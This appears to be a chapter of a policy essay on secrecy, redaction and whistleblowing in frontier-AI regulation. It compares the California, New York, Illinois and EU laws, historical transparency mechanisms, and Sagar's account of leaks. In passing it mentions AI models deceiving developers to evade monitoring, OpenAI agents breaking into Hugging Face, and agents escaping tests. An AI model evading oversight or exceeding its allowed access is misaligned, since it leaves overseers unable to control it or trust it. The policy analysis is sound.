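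The government's national security claim is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House argued that aspects of the evaluation had to stay secret, which is narrower than claiming that all seven pages must be withheld. Exemption 1 protects only information that officials have properly classified. By October the government was claiming it for the whole framework and saying that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

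There are innocent explanations. The official may have been speaking loosely, or about only part of the document. Agencies may also have classified the text after the request arrived. The 2009 classification order allows this if the government hasn't officially made the information public and a senior official directs the classification document by document. An anonymous remark to a reporter probably doesn't count as making it public officially, so it may not bind the government in court. Still, if officials classified the framework only after somebody asked for it, voters should know when they did and what had changed since August.

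The other exemptions vary in strength. A list of customers with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest competitors and attackers, so the government has a decent case for withholding names from the 28 messages. Exemption 3 rests on a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information companies share with the government. That law fits the messages better than it fits a framework the government wrote itself.

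Exemption 5 raises Kutz's problem. It protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly, but in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect the rules an agency applies, because Congress had meant to prevent secret law. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover some final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely, and criticised the government for wanting to govern by "secret law". Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the claim looks even weaker for the White House's framework, because the White House gave it to companies outside the government.

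As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read withheld records in private, and these seven pages would not take long to read. Judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security, but they look more closely at whether an agency could release part of a document. The published executive order already describes the 30-day access period and the role of trusted partners, so at least some of the framework is very likely safe to publish.

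## Laws that permit withholding and set limits on it

Congress never voted on whether the White House's seven-page framework should be secret, but other legislatures have openly debated how much companies and officials may withhold about AI risk. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on such withholding, and the European Union has one that works differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as sharing one template.

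California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect the same day, though companies don't have to hire an auditor until 2028. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026.

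| Question | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may be withheld? | Trade secrets, security-sensitive details and whatever other laws protect; all confidential filings | The same | The same, plus the auditor's full report and notes | Sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken a safeguard |
| Who decides? | The developer for published documents, the statute for filings | The same | The same | The developer for public summaries, the Commission for requests to see its files |
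| Must the withholding be marked and justified? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | No duty to mark it |
| Who sees the full version? | Nobody outside the company by express right | The same | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |
| When does it end? | No date; the company keeps the full text for 5 years | The same | The same; it keeps the audit report for 5 years after the model is withdrawn | No date; the company keeps its records for 10 years |

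The state laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies qualify. The laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

### Redaction and filing in California

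The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted text for five years.

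This comes much closer to Thompson's second-order publicity than the federal arrangement does. Elected legislators authorized the secrecy in an open vote, the statute gives the grounds, and readers can see where the gaps are. California's constitution also requires the legislature to explain any law that limits access to official records. For SB 53, its one-sentence explanation was that the companies' filings may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a fair reason for withholding some of what companies file, but the law exempts every such filing from disclosure in full.

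The duty to mark redactions has a large gap, because much of what companies must publish is summaries. A company has to explain why it blacked out a paragraph, but not why it left the same paragraph out of a summary. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover an omission that made the summary misleading, but someone would first have to discover the omission. Only the state attorney general can then sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

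The company also decides for itself whether a redaction is necessary. It knows its own trade secrets better than anyone, but it has no special expertise in national security. A federal official needs formal authority to classify a document for national security reasons, while a company in California can redact one for the same reasons without consulting any official.

SB 53 doesn't name anyone outside the company who may read the full text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, which is probably why the company has to keep it. The company may delete the text after five years, which can make the secret permanent, and the redaction rule sets no other date. The legislature could have required publication then unless the company could still justify the redaction.

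When SB 53 was signed, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed transparency first among the things the law would strengthen, but the law also creates a new body of confidential records. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which may include models the public has never heard of. These summaries are normally due every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public-records law covers neither kind of filing. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but SB 53 has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries.

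In return, from January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The report doesn't have to mention the internal-use assessments or count the documents that companies redacted, so voters won't have the yearly count of withheld reports that they need. With so few companies, people in the industry will also probably guess whose incident it was if the office describes one in any detail, so the office may keep its descriptions vague.

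Some alarming events won't appear in the report because they don't meet the definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or a loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody reported any injuries. California would probably have to count a similar break-in only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that met these conditions.

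### New York's recipients and Illinois's auditors

New York's redaction rule is almost identical to California's. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly text of the rewritten law, differs more in its rules on filings. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours to an office in the state's financial regulator. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other public bodies, and may decide for itself how far to consider trade secrets when it does. Its annual report, due from 2028, goes to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and to the senior minority member of two committees. Receiving its own copy by law is a real advantage for a minority party, since minority senators in Washington have had to ask for information by public letter.

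The New York office can also write rules that require companies to publish more, including information after an incident. This could fill some of the template's gaps without a new vote, though it lets an appointed official decide much of what voters learn.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and show it unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make the auditor read these documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and the developer's reasons for it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

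The auditor checks whether the company followed the rule on redactions, among other rules. An auditor who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions could therefore report that a company blacked out a passage without good reason. This judgment is fairly modest because it doesn't require deciding whether the model is safe, and it addresses the main weakness in California's law.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The company also redacts the auditor's report before anyone else sees it. State officials get the redacted copy, and the clause that gives them access on request also allows redactions. The law exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, but it never gives officials a right to obtain one. A private auditor bound by a confidentiality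 agreement will therefore probably know more about a company's risks than the state's elected attorney general.

### The European division between regulator and public

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them, unredacted access to their safety framework and to a report on each model. The Act requires officials not to disclose trade secrets or other confidential material.

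The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to mark what they removed. Officials in Brussels can check a public summary against the full report, which officials in Illinois have no right to do, but European voters can't see where something was removed. The code also doesn't require the AI Office to announce that it has found a summary misleading.

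The European Parliament voted for the AI Act but never voted on the code, which contains the rule about public summaries. A citizen who thinks the rule is too weak has to complain to the Commission, whose members she didn't elect. She can also ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The California exemption has no such override. Most of the regulation's exceptions expire after 30 years, though the commercial one can last longer.

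A law could combine the two approaches by giving a regulator the full text, as in Europe, and requiring companies to mark and explain each removal, as in California. Voters could then ask the regulator about a particular removal.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Some companies also publish risk findings that no statute requires. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports, published with redactions, that assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. In some circumstances it also promises to show outside reviewers a version with few or no redactions and let them comment publicly on its reasoning. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it gave METR a fuller version of a report on sabotage by AI models than it gave the public, and METR published its own review.

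This is better than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the reviewer assesses the company's argument about risk as well as its compliance with procedures. But Anthropic wrote the policy, chooses the reviewers and can change the terms. Voters can't choose the company's leaders or remove them for hiding a danger.

Anthropic's property rights and contracts may entitle it to keep a training method from competitors, but Mokrosinska's account implies that they don't authorize it to conceal a danger from the public. Only a legislature can authorize that, and California's has partly done so by listing the grounds for redaction.

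SB 53's redaction rule applies only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law. If Anthropic redacts part of a voluntary Risk Report, it doesn't have to explain why to the state or its readers. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, so California could fine Anthropic for a deceptive report even if the report was voluntary. The law also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that put its promise of outside review into that framework would be legally bound by it, at least until it amended the framework and published its reasons.

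### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Congress had to decide in 1999 how to treat evidence that could both protect the public and help an attacker. A 1990 law required industrial sites holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and about 15,000 sites did. Each plan included a worst-case scenario, which estimated how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance.

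The EPA had intended to post the plans online so that residents could press companies to make their plants safer. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets. The agency decided not to post the worst-case scenarios, but anyone could still have requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of August 1999 exempted chemical sites' worst-case accident scenarios from Freedom of Information Act requests for one year. During that year the executive branch had to assess how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of attack and how far disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents, then write lasting rules based on both assessments. The Act also required most sites to hold a public meeting and summarize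 their worst case for the neighbours.

Under the rules of August 2000, the government opened at least 50 reading rooms nationwide. Visitors who show photo identification and sign in can read the scenarios for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, as well as the scenarios for sites near their home or workplace. They can take notes but can't make copies. Officials who willfully release the restricted records face fines but not prison.

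These limits make bulk collection difficult but still let people answer local questions easily. A resident worried about one plant can read its file in an afternoon, but one person reading ten files a month would take 125 years to get through all 15,000. A group could divide the work, so the limits would slow determined collectors but not stop them.

The law let residents learn about nearby plants if they could get to a reading room, and it allowed the publication of national totals. The EPA counted 123 sites where a worst-case release could endanger more than a million people, and supporters of stronger security cited that figure for years before Congress authorized federal rules for chemical plants in 2006. The total didn't identify any plants, so it was of very little use to attackers. It is much harder to tell whether the restrictions prevented an attack, because nobody knows if anyone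 would have used the list.

Restricting the scenarios probably also meant giving up some safety. Reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory pollution begun in the late 1980s. Changes in reporting may explain some of the fall, but newspapers had also used the data to rank the worst polluters. The 1999 law forbids officials to publish rankings of named sites by their worst cases, so it removed the comparisons that would have embarrassed companies most. After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website, though the law hadn't required it.

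A reading room suits evidence that is dangerous mainly in bulk. California could use one for incident reports, since a single report may reveal little but a hundred could show an attacker which safeguards tend to fail. A reading room would not suit a working pathogen protocol, because one page of notes could give a visitor enough to cause the harm.

### Summaries of secret court opinions

Congress used a different method for secret legal interpretations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorizes certain kinds of spying, and its opinions are usually classified. In 2006 it approved an NSA program that collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The government relied on a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and argued that nearly all phone records were relevant. The statute was public, but hardly anyone would have guessed that the court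 read it this way. Voters found out in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute didn't authorize the program.

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 requires the director of national intelligence to review every opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. The director may redact the opinion before publishing it. If even a redacted version would endanger national security, the government can waive publication. The attorney general must then publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation, as far as security allows, and state that the court didn't write it.

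Such a summary is close to a gist for voters. It separates what the law now permits, which citizens need to know to debate the law, from the target and method of surveillance, which they mostly don't need to know. Even a waiver leaves a public trace, so in principle an interpretation of the law can't be a deep secret.

The government has since released many opinions, some quite damaging to it. One from April 2022 described improper FBI searches of a surveillance database for information about protesters and about donors to a congressional campaign. It became public in May 2023, in time for the debate over renewing the program. Congress tightened the rules on such searches when it renewed the program in 2024. The 2015 law is only partly responsible for these releases, because officials had begun releasing opinions in 2013 under pressure from the leaks.

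The duty still depends heavily on the officials it is meant to constrain. They decide which opinions are significant, and the public can't tell whether they have set aside one it would have considered important. Officials also argued that the duty didn't cover opinions from before June 2015, which include most of those that caused the scandal. Voters waited 13 months for the 2022 opinion, and in 2024 Congress gave officials 180 days to finish each review.

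A similar duty would have been useful in June 2026. The Commerce Department could have published the interpretation of export law it used to justify its order against Anthropic without describing the jailbreak. If the duty also covered agencies' own rules, the government would have had to publish at least a summary of the framework for reviewing models.

### What the limits cost

Every limit on secrecy has a drawback, usually delay or a greater chance of a leak. An informative explanation of a redaction can help an attacker find a weakness. If a company writes that it removed details of an unrepaired flaw in its monitoring system, readers learn that the flaw exists, which is why California lets companies keep the explanation vague. An archive of unredacted reports is worth stealing, so a company must guard it for as long as it has to keep it.

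Audits let more people see the secret and take time the company could have spent on its safeguards. An annual audit may also cover a model the company has already replaced. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can easily pay the fee, but they may have trouble finding skilled auditors. Summaries are cheaper and carry less risk of a leak, but their reliability depends on whoever writes them, as the white paper on Iraq showed.

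Confidential filing makes companies more candid but leaves the public less informed. That is reasonable for the first weeks after an incident, but harder to defend years later, when the company has repaired the fault and other developers could learn from it. American aviation handles this better in one respect. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes many of the individual reports, so readers learn what went wrong as well as how often.

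### Independent assessors and published criteria

The federal proposals of 2026 try to set limits of this kind on the review of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) raises the concern that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the classified threshold and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The paper models this on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

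The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. With secure buildings and cleared technical staff, they could plausibly catch testing flaws that otherwise only the NSA and the companies could notice. But they depend on their government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A center might readily report a statistical error but be much slower to report that officials had lowered the threshold to help a favoured company.

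The federation concedes that an assessor would need time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts and facilities. Time may be the bigger problem, since the government has a model for at most 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The centers could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, and spot-checking individual results later. Voters would benefit directly only if the assessor could publish something. A single sentence on whether it found the benchmark sound would reveal almost no sensitive information.

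The federation's other proposal would have fewer drawbacks and probably help more people. NIST, consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital could then see whether it qualified and argue its case if officials refused. In August De Mooy said roughly 100 organizations had access and called the selection an "industrial policy without accountability". Publishing the criteria would show attackers which kinds of organization have early access, but the executive order already makes clear that early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the government could still withhold the organizations' names.

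De Mooy's proposals go further. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The government would publish yearly figures on the models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the whole program back to the legislature for renewal. Officials who repeatedly failed to report would therefore risk losing the program, which they don't under the state laws.

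She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a defined legal power. This would protect companies against endless delay but could be dangerous. A developer could gain by answering questions slowly, though pausing the review period while officials wait for information would deal with that. An understaffed agency might also run out of time on the model that most needed study, so officials would need a legal power they could use quickly and justify afterward.

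### The draft federal act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would put some federal requirements into statute. In July the Congressional Research Service described it as a discussion draft with provisions for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models, and De Mooy adds that it includes independent audits. Unlike the executive order, such a statute would need a vote of Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

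According to De Mooy, the draft uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, to identify the models it covers. The NSA's threshold is classified, but this one is published, so developers can predict whether the law will apply to their models. Voters are much less able to check whether it applies, because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used. De Mooy also warns that developers can stay under the threshold, or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing, so she would use the threshold only to decide which models need closer testing.

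An audit requirement can have very different results depending on who receives the full report, as Illinois and Europe show. In a federal act, the important terms for voters would be whether officials get the unredacted text, whether the public can see where passages are missing, and whether Congress hears about a bad result without asking. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers part of this. De Mooy says it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Members would learn of an incident soon enough to hold a hearing, though one of them might disclose it too early.

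A federal law could also reduce what the states receive. California's emergency office may let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require the company to tell California anything. The office would then have less to put in its annual report, and the evidence would go to federal officials, who might not have to publish a report. New York has guarded against this by requiring companies that comply through a federal rule to send the state copies of their reports at the same time.

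## Leaks and whistleblowing when authorized oversight fails

Auditors, committees and regulators can tell voters only what they are allowed and willing to disclose. If they keep quiet about an abuse, voters usually learn of it only if somebody breaks secrecy rules. Sagar thinks democracies rely on such rule-breaking far more than democratic theorists admit.

### Overseers whom nobody can watch

Sagar describes a problem that remains even when voters have done everything Thompson asks, openly authorizing some secrecy and choosing an official to decide what it covers. Voters still can't tell whether the official hid a finding to protect them or himself. If they appoint an overseer to review the withheld finding, the overseer's work is also secret, so they have the same doubt about the overseer.

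When someone sues for a classified record, American judges have had the power since 1974 to decide for themselves whether it deserves its classification, but they have nearly always sided with the government. The Supreme Court explained in 1985 that the director of central intelligence knows "the whole picture" and judges don't. According to Eric Posner's review of Sagar's later book, *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar approves of this restraint, partly because courts that heard such cases in secret might lose their reputation for neutrality.

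Legislators have less access than they need. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the warrantless wiretapping program from the press. Sagar argues that better access wouldn't solve the problem. Alexander Hamilton assumed in *The Federalist* that any legislature would contain someone honest enough to warn voters of a conspiracy. But a committee that handles secrets has to forbid members from giving such warnings on their own, because one member could then undo the whole group's decision. The majority therefore decides what to disclose. A majority from the president's party may help him hide an abuse, while an opposition majority may publish a justified secret to embarrass him.

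A public inquiry held years later avoids relying on overseers whom nobody watches, but someone in government still has to release the files. Officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush issued an order letting a sitting president withhold his predecessors' papers. A new administration may also release only the files that embarrass the previous one.

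That leaves leaking, which Sagar calls circumvention. It works because it doesn't depend on the good faith of the people it exposes. The wiretapping, the secret transfers of detainees and the interrogation methods of the 2000s all reached the public through newspapers. Jason Manosevitz, who reviewed Sagar's book for a CIA journal in 2014, adds that in Sagar's account Congress investigates quite well once it learns from a leak where to look.

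In a review of Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks*, Steven Aftergood (2014) thinks Sagar gives up on authorized oversight too quickly. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel inside the executive branch heard appeals against classification decisions. It overturned 27 percent of those decisions completely and another 41 percent partly. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary voluntarily opened decades of nuclear records. The panel's figures probably overstate how well the system works, because people tend to appeal the refusals that look weakest, and many of the appeals concern old documents. But they show that officials sometimes overrule other officials without pressure from a leak.

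### Five conditions for a leak

Sagar opposes legalizing leaking because a state would contradict itself if it gave one official the authority to classify a document and another the authority to release it on her own judgment. He asks when an official may be morally justified in breaking the law. Aftergood quotes the book's five conditions: the disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence", not threaten public safety disproportionately, be as limited in scope and scale as possible, and be made publicly by the leaker.

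The last condition, that leakers identify themselves, lets people examine their motives. Anonymous sources can mislead the public as easily as officials can. Judith Miller's anonymously sourced articles in The New York Times helped make the case for invading Iraq, and other journalists discredited them only after the war had begun. Sagar relaxes the condition for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because few people would report it under their own names.

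Jack Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), finds Sagar's recommendations "too impractical and too restrictive". Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA show why the conditions are hard to apply. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most of them, though people still dispute how much harm he did and whether he took more documents than he needed. Sagar thought Snowden had exposed lawful programs. William Scheuerman, in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015), replies that Snowden's main complaint was that the programs were illegal, and that Sagar comes close to treating as lawful whatever powerful officials call lawful.

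A federal appeals court had by then agreed with Snowden that the statute didn't authorize the phone records program. It could rule because his leak had given the plaintiffs proof that the government was collecting their records. An official who wants to meet Sagar's first condition may therefore have to predict a ruling that nobody can obtain until she leaks. A fairer test would be whether she had good legal grounds for believing that officials were abusing their power, though this gives more weight to her private judgment.

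Aftergood is most troubled that Snowden fled instead of standing trial. In a 2009 hearing, Judge T.S. Ellis said he had no problem with people leaking secrets so long as they answered for it in court. But American courts have not let people charged under the Espionage Act argue that a disclosure served the public, so a leaker who stood trial would accept punishment without a hearing on whether she was right to leak.

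### The unelected leaker

Sagar objects to leaks because the leakers, reporters and publishers involved are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives". Voters can remove a minister who misjudges what should be secret, but they have no such power over a leaker who substitutes her judgment for his.

He tests several replies. One is that the public has tacitly agreed to leaks by tolerating them. But tolerating a practice doesn't authorize it, and a popular leak has no more democratic authority than a popular secret. Another reply is that the leaker resembles someone engaged in civil disobedience. But protesters who sit down in a road break the law openly and bear the penalty themselves, whereas an anonymous leaker hides and puts other people's safety at risk. Scheuerman's defence of Snowden answers part of this objection, because Snowden gave his name and appealed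 to the law instead of to his own conscience.

A more cautious suggestion is for insiders to report abuses only to authorized overseers. Sagar answers with an exchange from the Senate's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence. Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, said that some analysts would always feel pressured to change their findings. The committee's interviewer said they couldn't find any such analysts. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr replied. That leaves Sagar with open whistleblowing, which solves most of the legitimacy problem but usually ends the whistleblower's career. He concludes that democratic oversight partly depends on the courage of private individuals.

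The objection that leakers usurp public decisions is weaker against some leaks than others. When an official reveals that a minister lied about a test, voters and legislators still decide what happens next, with a fact they were missing. She has decided on her own that they should know it, but she takes much less authority from others than someone who publishes an attack method to force a model off the market, leaving nobody else anything to decide.

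It is weaker still against an employee of an AI company. Mokrosinska's account gives a developer no democratic authority to hide a danger, so an employee who reveals one overrides her employer rather than her fellow citizens. Sagar's first condition also needs rewording, because a company has no public authority to abuse. The closest equivalent is breaking a safety law or deceiving the public or a regulator about a danger. But if she publishes a passage that the company lawfully redacted under California's statute, she overrides a decision that an elected legislature allowed the company to make.

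### When the proof is also the danger

Snowden's documents proved that the NSA was collecting phone records, but readers could not use the documents to collect such records themselves. Evidence about an AI model can be more dangerous to publish. The most convincing proof that a model helps novices with a pathogen is a transcript of the model doing it, which could give readers the same help. Sagar's demand for clear evidence then conflicts with his demand for safety.

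In the invented pathogen case, suppose the ministers tell the public that tests found "no meaningful help", and a scientist at the institute knows its report said "material help". She can show they were wrong by releasing one sentence of the report, its date and the email that delivered it to them. None of this would help anyone grow the pathogen. The transcript would prove little more about the ministers and would reveal the method, so the condition on limited scope rules out releasing it. As with the Iraq white paper, the least dangerous parts of a finding can often prove that officials misdescribed it.

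Disclosing a risk that nobody has lied about is harder to justify. Ministers may, for example, be withholding a model's name for a few weeks while the company repairs its filter. An insider who names the model early exposes no abuse and may send attackers to it. She also may not know that the repair is nearly finished, because people inside an organization often see one test but not what happened next. She has a better case if the ministers allowed the release of a model that exceeded their own published limit and told nobody. That would be a deep secret about a broken rule, and she could reveal it without naming the model.

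Publicly disclosing how to produce the harm is nearly always wrong, even when officials have behaved badly, because a whistleblower can instead send the method to someone able to fix the problem. Security researchers do publish software flaws when a company ignores them, often after about 90 days, and the threat of publication makes companies act. This custom could reasonably extend to a jailbreak of a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can repair or withdraw the model. It doesn't suit a pathogen protocol or a jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded, because no one could fix the problem after publication.

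Outside researchers can check a leaked score by testing the model themselves, but only after the model is released. Before then, the public may get what Sagar calls "a battle of leaks and counterleaks", in which each side releases only the parts of the record that support its case.

### What the law protects

American law protects only some of the reports insiders make about AI risk. California's SB 53 and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers civil servants, are in force. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

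| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers at AI companies | Most federal civil servants, but not NSA staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of law, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger |
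| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers | Anyone, including the press, unless a statute or classification forbids it |
| Can a nondisclosure agreement stop them? | Not from making these reports | Not from making these reports | Not from making protected reports |
| Classified evidence | Gives no permission to disclose it | Gives no permission to disclose it | Only to inspectors general and a few other authorized recipients |

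SB 53 protects employees who report misleading safety claims better than its critics suggest. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, which is a hard standard to meet for someone who has seen one worrying test. But the law also protects reports that a developer has violated the law itself, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a published summary misstates a test can take the proof to the attorney general, even if her contract forbids it.

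Voters may hear very little of what whistleblowers report about AI risk. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general has to publish only an annual summary with the details combined and the names removed. The definition of an employee covered by the state's AI whistleblower protections is also narrow. A researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for safety probably falls outside it and has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of broken laws.

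The federal bill would protect more people and wouldn't require them to foresee a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who realized beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape their test and reach Hugging Face. Current law might not have protected her if she had warned a government body, because no law may have been broken yet. They point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades and that courts haven't read it as requiring a disaster. They also say that a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced in June, improves on the bill by adding contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), however, treats the original bill as already covering them.

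Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported on November 5 that it was still pending. It will lapse with this Congress in January unless it passes alone or as part of the defense bill. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, could remove some existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build models, and that the office of one of its sponsors expects it to federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's whistleblower sections could be lost as a result. Sayidali and colleagues say the federal draft has its own protections but rank it below Grassley's bill.

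Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects a private employee who takes confidential evidence to a newspaper, though federal law sometimes protects a civil servant who does. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was about to remove marshals from overnight flights to save money, days after warning them of a hijacking plot. The agency reversed the decision within a day and later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 could protect him because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. His leak could have helped a hijacker if the agency had gone ahead with the cuts, but it also gave Congress time to object.

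An employee of CAISI, the government's testing unit, might have a similar claim if she disclosed an unclassified report showing a danger that officials had concealed. She would have to leave out the developer's trade secrets, because a separate statute makes it a crime for officials to release them. Disclosing the White House framework would qualify only if she reasonably believed that it revealed wrongdoing or danger, not merely because the public had an interest in reading it.

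For classified findings, such as results from the NSA's benchmark, whistleblower law relies on the overseers Sagar doubts. NSA staff can go to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. Reporting this way may well correct an abuse, and it keeps dangerous details away from attackers, but voters won't know it has happened. Congress has shown little interest in allowing wider disclosure. Aftergood recalls that in 2000 both houses voted to make every unauthorized disclosure of classified information a felony, but President Clinton vetoed the bill.

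### From the 2024 letter to the 2026 resignation

Companies kept their staff quiet mainly by contract. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

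The letter's signers proposed a sequence of steps rather than a general freedom to leak. Companies would first create an anonymous channel to their boards, to regulators and to an independent expert body. The signers accepted that once this channel existed, staff should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If the channel failed, companies would not punish staff who then went public. This is close to Sagar's condition on limited scope. California has since required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, but no law protects private employees who go public after such a channel fails.

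Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the people building it sincerely believed this. He said executives and senior researchers used milder language with the press than in private. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post had more than 125 million views.

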